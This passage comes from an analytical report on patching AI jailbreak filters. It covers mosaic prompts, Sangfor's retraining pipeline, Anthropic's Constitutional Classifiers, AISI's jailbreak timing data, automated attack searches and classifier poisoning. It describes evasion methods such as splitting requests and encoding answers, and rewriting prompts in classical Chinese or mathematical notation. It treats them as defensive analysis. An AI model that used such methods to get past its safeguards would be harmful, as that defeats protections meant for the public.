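Some requests would defeat a filter even if patching worked perfectly. A filter gives the same score to the same text in the same context, but a bank's security engineer and a thief can both ask how people break the encryption that banks use. Vassilev gives a similar sentence as an example of ambiguity, since it could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or an attacker. A patch can't allow the question for the engineer and block it for the thief unless the system has some information about who is asking. How much this matters in practice depends on how many dangerous requests defenders also need to make.

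A patch also can't help a filter recognise a harmful project that a user has split across separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "mosaic prompts", and their main example is malicious software made of functions that all have ordinary uses. The filter could stop this only by blocking requests for those functions, which would also block a lot of legitimate programming.

To split a task, the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a user could obtain any forbidden text by asking for one letter at a time, but would have to know the text already. Splitting should therefore help an expert more than a novice, unless the novice can also get the plan from the model.

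A filter can't reliably block harm that nobody can yet recognise. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem, about output filters, for answers whose harm neither the filter nor the model can assess at the time. It holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text, so the theorem doesn't apply to something like a plainly written recipe for a known poison.

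Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add user monitoring and access controls. Monitoring could reveal split-up tasks, and access controls could let the engineer ask questions that the thief can't.

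## How is a filter patched, and how far does a patch reach?

Developers usually patch a filter by training it on examples of the attack that got past it. The fullest public account of this is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It describes six patches made between April and June 2026 to the filter of Sangfor Technologies, a security company in China whose customers include banks. Two of the researchers work at Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the figures are largely the company's own.

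### One patch, step by step

Sangfor's first patch dealt with harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. Like most patches, it started with a report. Sangfor's staff collect new attacks from customers, their own red team, research papers and security forums. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its classifiers and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

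If the person who finds an attack keeps it secret, the developer has to spot it in the traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a filter that retrains itself when a prompt looks unlike anything in its training data. In tests by Ming and colleagues, the filter never reacted to two kinds of harmful misinformation, because they read like ordinary text.

The developer then reproduces the attack to confirm that it works. At Sangfor, this means collecting at least 30 examples and writing a description of the technique, which takes about two hours. The company keeps a person in charge of this step partly to stop outsiders from corrupting the process with fake reports. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that corrupting 1% of an open classifier's training data could make it block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a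 chosen feature.

Thirty examples are too few to train on, so language models write about 4,000 more. For the classical-Chinese attack, the models inferred the rewriting rules and applied them to stored requests from ten categories of harm. They also rewrote harmless requests this way, so the filter would not learn to treat classical Chinese itself as dangerous. Writing the examples takes about five hours, and checking and selecting them takes another three. This step fails when the models can't imitate the attack well. Of the 15 threats that Sangfor's system handled in those months, the only one it couldn't fix used a language the models handled poorly.

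Next, the developer either moves the filter's threshold or retrains the filter. Moving the threshold is quick, but it also blocks other inputs with similar scores. Sangfor retrains, which takes about six hours. It starts from the same base model each time and uses the saved examples from all earlier patches, so it can discard a bad version without affecting later ones.

The new version must then pass a test. Ming and colleagues use the F1 score,

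F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of blocked requests that were really harmful and R is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocked. Missed attacks lower R, and false positives lower P. Sangfor deploys the new version if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes fresh examples, and anything in between gets a round of corrective training.

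A test like this can mislead if the harmless examples are too easy. A filter that can tell requests for betting tips from cooking questions might still block someone who wants help to stop gambling. So when Sangfor patched its filter against requests for help to gamble, it also trained the filter on harmless requests about gambling.

The whole cycle takes 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Deployment can still go wrong, as in the bug that let text through after Anthropic's filter had flagged it, so the developer should test the patched system again in the form users will get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, although outside testers could not verify one fix to its earlier GPT-5.5.

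### One prompt, a family of prompts, or a whole mechanism

If a patch blocks only the exact prompt in the report, the attacker can get round it by changing a few words. A broader patch blocks a family of rewordings, so the attacker has to find a different version of the trick. The broadest patches block a whole mechanism, such as hiding a request in any kind of code, so the attacker has to find a different mechanism.

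FAR.AI's testers assume that most patches are narrow. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain that they usually adapt public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expect companies to have already patched widely shared prompts. They expect the underlying mechanism to still work in a new prompt. They did not compare copied prompts with adapted ones, but their results fit the assumption. By randomly combining 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

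Improvements in one subject may not carry over to another either. When experts chose the combinations, they found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues don't establish what xAI changed, so the improvement in biology may not have come from a patch.

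*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a patch reaches. The researchers took six published jailbreak strategies and prepared a variant of each, which they kept out of the training data. One strategy, for instance, disguised requests with a cipher, and its variant used a different cipher. The defender saw a few successful attacks from each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate these attacks, and the defender used the imitations to update an input filter protecting three different models.

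The best method was to fine-tune the filter on the imitations together with harmless requests. After the defender had observed just one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

Another method used a language model to write text patterns that matched the attacks. The patterns also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the classifier did. This makes sense because a text pattern depends on particular wording, while a trained classifier can learn features that remain when the wording changes. The classifier also benefited from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on repeated copies of the observed example, familiar and unseen attacks together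 succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

The unseen variants were closely related to attacks the filter had been trained on, and the researchers had chosen them in advance. Nobody studied the patched filter to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues concede that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks that evade it. They also assume that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards by reviewing the model's answers, which would be hard if the attack also hid the harm from the reviewer.

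Sangfor's record allows a harder comparison because each patch dealt with a different threat. The table lists the threats in the order Sangfor patched them and gives F1 scores.

| Threat | Before any patch | After patches for earlier threats only | After its own patch | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | – | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
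| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Five patches written for other threats raised the score on requests disguised in mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the sixth, written for that technique, added another 28. The final filter also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks it had not trained on, which Ming and colleagues reproduced from other researchers' published versions of the three disguises. So a patch seems to work against other versions of the technique it was written for, but not much beyond them. The test sets were fixed, so the scores don't show how long the filter would resist someone who had studied it.

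More recent research tries to find new attacks before outsiders do. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously against an attacking program that also keeps changing. This resembles adversarial training, the method that held up best for image classifiers. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful material in nine benchmarks, but that figure does not account for false positives. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead uses a filter that consults stores of knowledge about prompts and responses, which it can update as attacks change. Across more than ten kinds of jailbreak, it detected 93.1% of attacks from the input alone. Its F1 score, which does account for false positives, was 95.8%. Both results are less informative about an attacker who adapts to the updated filter.

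### A filter designed to be retrained

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to be patched. Sharma and colleagues generate the training data from a written set of rules, called a constitution, so a developer can cover a new kind of dangerous content by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. To cover a new way of disguising requests, the developer can add it to the transformations applied to those examples. The constitution also lists what to allow, so the same process can correct false positives.

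Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports got more than six answers at that level, but Sharma and colleagues think the automatic grader overrated the usefulness of many of the highest-scoring answers, because it could award points for length alone.

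The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. The developers responded by expanding the list of permitted content, resetting the thresholds and varying the training data more. The improved classifiers' rules covered the same weapons, but the classifiers refused only about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the attacks that participants had used against the prototype. However, nobody had designed those attacks for the improved system.

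A further version, with rules about chemical weapons only, cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reports that this version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a rise too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The test included disguises that Sharma and colleagues had left out of the training data, so the classifiers had learned to block more than the attacks they were trained on. But the test did not let attackers adapt their prompts to the filter.

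In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its safety classifiers and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons within a week. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the filter. Participants also had an automatic grader to confirm when an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

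Anthropic's further tests found two general weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the question. The disguises made the model less accurate. In one test of two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

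The developers replaced both the input filter and the output filter with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, rather than training the old filters on more examples of each disguise. They didn't need to train it specially, because the existing type of input classifier worked well when they ran it on both sides of the conversation. This patch is aimed at a mechanism, because the filter now has the text that explains the code words, whichever ones the attacker chooses.

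The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so the developers built the two-stage version to reduce this. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from numbers the assistant already computes internally as it writes. Reading those numbers takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

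Cunningham and colleagues compared the versions by counting high-risk vulnerabilities (at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions).

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
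| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the old system in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, because the researchers had set its thresholds differently for this comparison. Measured from that rate, the drop is about a third.

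The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final version had been as easy to break as the old one, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different underlying models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes over time. For the two-stage version, the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

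### Why false positives pile up and old holes reopen

Attackers disguise their requests using kinds of text that ordinary users also write, so a filter trained to block a disguise can also block those users. Programmers send encoded text, novelists write in character, and students of literature quote classical Chinese. The new classifier for Fable 5, for example, flags ordinary coding work more often than the previous one did.

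If each patch is a separate blocking rule, these errors can only add up. If a developer adds twenty rules and each blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block 1%. Removing a rule would let the attack it was written for succeed again, so the list tends to grow.

Retraining can avoid this if the training data includes enough harmless examples of the same style. Before Sangfor's role-play patch, the filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the patch, it caught about 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. The share of harmless requests blocked depends heavily on the mix of training examples. When Ming and colleagues trained the gambling patch only on examples that the filter had found difficult, it blocked 8.8% of harmless gambling requests, compared with 1.5% for their usual mix.

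The effect of a long series of patches on ordinary users is less clear. After six patches, Sangfor's filter scored about the same as before on six general benchmarks, and slightly better on most of them. But these were F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error, so false positives could have risen without lowering the score if the filter also caught more harmful requests. Peng and colleagues measured refusals directly and found only a small increase with their best method. However, their test conversations came from the same public collection as the harmless training examples, which probably helped keep the increase small.

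A developer may also choose to accept more false positives. OpenAI estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. It admits that this can hinder harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Removing a patch's false positives can let an old attack through again. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and an old attack scores 0.55. A patch against role-play attacks raises the scores of many harmless stories, and users complain. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.6 to let the stories through, the old attack works again, even though the examples that taught the filter to catch it haven't changed. Exempting certain kinds of requests carries a similar risk, since an attacker can try to disguise a harmful request as an exempt one.

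Retraining can also reopen a hole directly, because the same parameters produce the filter's score for every request, and adjusting them for a new attack can change the scores of old attacks. This is most likely if the developer trains only on the new examples, which is why Sangfor keeps the old examples in the training data. Even so, when Ming and colleagues added the role-play patch without the corrective training, the scores on all four earlier threats fell by 1.5 to 2 points. With the corrective training, each score ended up above its previous level or within half a point of it.

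The corrective training lowered the filter's score on requests disguised in mathematical notation to 68.7, compared with 73.2 for the version without it. Sangfor had not yet patched that technique, and its deployment rule requires tests only on the new threat and those it has patched before, so such a drop would not have delayed the release.

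## Do attacks become more expensive as filters are patched?

Patching a filter against a known attack makes attackers work harder only if the next attack is more difficult to find. That depends on how many ways remain to get past the filter and how quickly new ones appear.

### Two models of the race

In one model, a filter has a fixed number of flaws and each patch removes one. Suppose there are 20, and a skilled tester would need an average of 200 hours to find any particular one. The tester finds the first flaw in about 10 hours. After ten patches the next flaw takes about 20 hours, and after nineteen patches the last one takes 200. An equally skilled attacker would need the same amount of time, so the first ten patches double the time an attack takes and the next nine multiply it by ten. Real flaws aren't equally hard to find. Testers usually find the easy ones early, so the time might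 rise faster at the start than it does in this model.

In the other model, new flaws keep appearing because the developer retrains the filter, releases a new model or adds features. Suppose five new flaws appear each month and the developer's testers search for 100 hours a month. When flaws are plentiful, the testers find more than five a month and the number shrinks. When flaws are scarce, they find fewer than five and the number grows. It settles where they find five a month, or one every 20 hours. In general,

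hours to find the next flaw = E / r

where E is the hours of searching per month and r is the number of new flaws per month. An equally skilled attacker also needs about 20 hours, and more years of patching at the same rate don't change that. The developer can raise the cost by searching more or by introducing fewer flaws, but the cost falls again if the searching stops.

Both models assume that the flaws already exist and only have to be found. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues instead modelled filtering as a game in which each side anticipates the other. For instance, a spam filter designer who expects senders to pad their messages with innocent words might give those words less weight in advance. A sender who expects this will disguise the message some other way. Which side gains then depends on how much each change costs the side that makes it.

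### The older debate about software

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that fixing security flaws in software leaves fewer for criminals to use, as people who look for flaws generally assume. He found no substantial improvement in software quality, and he could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years. He did not show that the rate is constant, but his results cast doubt on the value of a lot of expensive work on finding flaws.

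In a mailing-list discussion of the paper in 2004, Rescorla argued that a flaw found by a researcher who tells nobody causes no break-ins until an attacker finds it too or somebody discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find. If a researcher fixes one, the chance that an attacker would have found that same flaw next is one in 1,000. If the program has only five flaws, the chance is one in five.

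Another member of the list, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough to settle it. Simon's objection seems stronger for jailbreaks, because attackers copy and adapt one another's published techniques. A developer who patches a published jailbreak blocks an attack that people would have tried, even if there are endless others. Rescorla's argument applies better to searching for flaws that no attacker has found yet.

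*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD, a free operating system, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and had a more encouraging result: strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported flaws fell. About 61% of the code in the latest version had not changed since before the study began. Of the flaws reported during the study, 62% were already there when it began, in old code that the developers were gradually cleaning up.

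But new code kept adding flaws. Ozment and Schechter counted at most about one reported flaw per 30,000 new or altered lines in each version, and expected the figures to rise as people found more. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both products became more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. This fits a mixture of the two models, in which patching removes old flaws faster than new code adds them.

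A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of flaws is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work went into finding and fixing them, which is a good reason to measure a filter's security by the effort each break took.

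The OpenBSD result may not apply to AI filters, because most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for years. AI companies release new models every few months, and parts of the filter can change with the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it has to train and tune them separately for each model because this activity differs between models. OpenAI can train each new classifier on the old attacks it has collected, but the new classifier may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

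When an AI company patches a filter on its own servers, it protects every user of that service at once. This is an advantage over ordinary software, where a company that publishes a fix also reveals the hole to attackers, who can exploit it against customers who are slow to install the update.

### How long expert testers needed

The most useful public record for AI safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts test models in partnership with the companies that make them. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The table combines the report's figures with later findings on two OpenAI models.

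| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, released in 2024 or 2025 | Biological | 10 minutes | Testers applied a publicly known flaw |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Testers had to develop a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | The attack also worked on multi-step agent tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | Testers saw the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions |

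The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as an improvement "between model generations". But AISI describes the systems only as two leading ones released six months apart, so they may have come from different companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a tester says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. A tenfold difference between providers could account for much of the 40-fold increase.

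The two times also measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a flaw that someone else had already published, while the 7 hours included inventing an attack. If someone had published the second attack, another tester might have needed only minutes to apply it until the company patched it. The testers had to invent an attack for the second system, whereas a known one had been enough for the first. Successful patching should have this effect, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

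Patching was also not the only change. AISI credits the progress to new kinds of safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Two data points are too few to determine how much each contributed.

GPT-5.5 took slightly less time to break than the second unnamed system, but this doesn't show that progress stalled, because its testers sought help with cyberattacks rather than biology. AISI calls biological misuse one of the most heavily defended areas and says that jailbreaks are often much easier to find elsewhere. It suggests that misuse may be easier to block without hindering useful work in areas with fewer harmless applications. The gap also appears in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, where the monitoring system caught 94.8% of difficult biology examples but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity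 ones. If cybersecurity filters used to be much weaker than biology filters, six hours could be a large improvement, but AISI has published no earlier cybersecurity time for comparison.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured. The six hours are therefore the time it took to break the system before those updates, and the time needed afterwards is unknown.

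The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to measuring the effect of repeated patching. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The attacks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

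This looks more like the model in which flaws keep appearing, or like one with too many flaws for a few patches to fix. But OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took. If the first took two hours and the last took nine, patching was making attacks take longer even though the testers succeeded every time.

The testers also had much more information than a real attacker would. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors the conversation and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' decisions in real time. Such access lets a tester see why an attempt failed and fix it. FAR.AI's $14,200 search found no universal jailbreak for the same model, but the testers, methods and access all differed.

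### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The evidence on how hard its safeguards are to break comes mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Four private organisations tested the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks, which for cybersecurity meant developing working exploits in a benchmark. AISI's list of posts includes one from September 2026 about the model's own behaviour in simulated cyberattacks, but none about how hard its safeguards are to break.

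The result is encouraging because four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to fix what they found. However, the test conditions for GPT-5.6 and Astra probably differed. OpenAI let the GPT-5.6 testers read the monitor's reasoning, but for Astra it mentions only feedback about which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. It also describes the criteria for a successful attack differently. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first check if it produced forbidden answers to several test requests, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks.

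OpenAI also tested the models without their filters on a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%. The comparison favours Astra, since OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also resisted attackers that adapted during a conversation better than earlier models did. That is stronger evidence that attacks are becoming more expensive, although it concerns refusal training and not the filter.

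Patches appear to last from one model to the next and to cover close variations, but people keep finding new kinds of attack. When OpenAI tried previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards on, none led to a qualifying exploit, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks that got help with exploit development. The company says it has put mitigations in place.

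The evidence suggests that, for the best-defended systems, an attacker who could once use a published trick may now need an expert to spend hours finding a new one. Nobody has published repeated measurements of how long attacks take, for the same kind of misuse and with the same access, that show whether that time is still rising.

### What a large automated search can find

Expert hours matter less if software can search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that search would cost more than $700,000, which is far beyond what a lone novice could afford but within reach of a state or a large criminal group.

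OpenAI searched for jailbreaks using several methods, including mathematical optimisation and reinforcement learning, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added further mitigations, it succeeded on none.

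The drop to zero applies to only one static attack. The 10.0% is more informative because it means the safeguards were already blocking most of what the jailbreak would otherwise have achieved. AISI's experts needed only hours to find attacks that appeared to keep the model's abilities on public hacking benchmarks. The two groups used different tests, but their results suggest that an expert with detailed feedback could still do better than a very large automated search.

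The 700,000 hours are the total for the whole campaign, not the time to the first success, so they don't measure the effort needed for a break. They also can't be compared directly with the figure for Astra. OpenAI estimates that one part of its search on Astra took 200,000 GPU hours, but this counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not the attacking models. OpenAI also says that newer attackers get more out of the same amount of computing, so a smaller number of GPU hours could represent a more thorough search.

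Automated attacks are improving elsewhere too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers can use the same kind of tool to train their models. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learns by playing against a defending model and is particularly good at prompt injection. OpenAI trained Astra against it, and the share of queries in which Astra resisted indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 480 attempts on average for one success, up from about 27. The training resembles the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, except that OpenAI controls both players. The improvement might be smaller against a real attacker, who can choose a strategy that GPT-Red never tried.

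A more capable model is not automatically harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship: the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A stronger model can even be easier to exploit if its filter doesn't improve along with it. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

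### Why reuse costs so much less than discovery

OpenAI argues that its safeguards make attacks harder because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That would be true if one failure ended the project, since an attacker who got through each exchange 90% of the time would complete 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry blocked exchanges would need only about 56 attempts on average to complete the same 50, so the effort would grow in proportion to the length of the task. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI suspending accounts or ending conversations after a few blocks. A universal jailbreak removes most of the added effort, because the attacker can use the same technique for every exchange.

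The first attacker may spend hours or days finding a technique, but anyone who learns of it afterwards needs only the time it takes to apply it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A group like that doesn't have to match AISI's experts if it can learn techniques that others have found. How long such a technique stays easy to use depends on how soon the developer hears about it and patches it.

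Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers often learn about jailbreaks late. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google replies that such problems need long-term work and aren't suited to a disclosure programme. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which earns part of its income from testing models, so he stands to gain if companies pay more attention to outside testers. The pair also report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

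Even when a company responds to a report of a flaw, its confidentiality rules may leave other companies' models vulnerable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly allows such warnings. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, but there is no public information on how much they do so. Attackers can trade techniques without these restrictions, so an attack that one company has patched may still work on a competitor's model.

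## What should a test of a patched filter measure?

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's patches made GPT-5.6 Sol harder to break without times for each round of AISI's tests. A developer can check whether a patch made its own filter harder to break by taking the same measurements before and after the patch. In the invented example below, someone has reported a jailbreak that relies on role-play.

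| Measurement | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt: harmful requests answered | 90% | 0% |
| Rewordings of that prompt: harmful requests answered | 85% | 6% |
| Other kinds of attack, kept out of the patch's training data: harmful requests answered | 12% | 11% |
| New adaptive attack: median tries to first success | 40 | 55 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.12% |
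| Time from report to verified fix | – | 9 days |

A developer who published only the top row could claim a complete fix. The full table shows that the filter now stops one trick but blocks more than twice as many harmless requests, and that an attacker with a new idea needs only about 40% more tries to break it.

### From the reported prompt to a new attack

Replaying the reported prompt shows whether the patch blocks it. This takes almost no effort, so the developer can repeat the test at every later release to check that the filter still blocks the prompt. The test doesn't show how the filter handles any other prompt.

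Rewordings of an attack show whether the patch covers the trick or only one way of writing it. Software can produce thousands of rewordings, but they may all use the same few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers used two published tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, with prompt injections. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies in three new ways. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. One attack hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, while no attack hijacked the other copy on more than 11. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

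The researchers think that a tool that finds one working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but these compared only wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. A test of rewordings should therefore count the techniques it covers as well as the prompts.

To see whether a patched filter has learned anything more general, the developer can test it on kinds of attack left out of the patch's training data. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *TRACE* on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to list signs of manipulation and score the risk before each reply. This is a form of refusal training, but the same test would suit a filter. The training conversations came from five automated attack methods, and the test added two more. The average share of harmful requests that the model answered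 fell from 79% to 13% across the five familiar methods, and from 65% to 20% across the two unfamiliar ones.

Most of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar methods, although two methods are a small sample. All seven methods also spread a harmful request over a conversation, so the unfamiliar ones were not entirely new to the model. A developer could make a patch look general by choosing held-out attacks that closely resemble the reported one.

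A new adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker chooses the technique after seeing how the patched filter behaves. The researchers who compared the two collections also built a defence, PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made injections succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on a public benchmark. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries hijacked the agent on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, but only the adaptive test showed that the defence still had weaknesses.

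A test that compares a filter before and after a patch should give attackers the same hours, queries, money, access and information both times. Keeping their skill the same is harder, because a team that broke the old version starts the second round with useful experience, and a new team may be better or worse than the first. One solution is to have a new team attack both versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

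The model's settings also have to stay the same between tests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that, in Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%. If a developer turned that mode on between testing the old filter and the patched one, the patch would appear to have caused the drop.

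### False positives and delay

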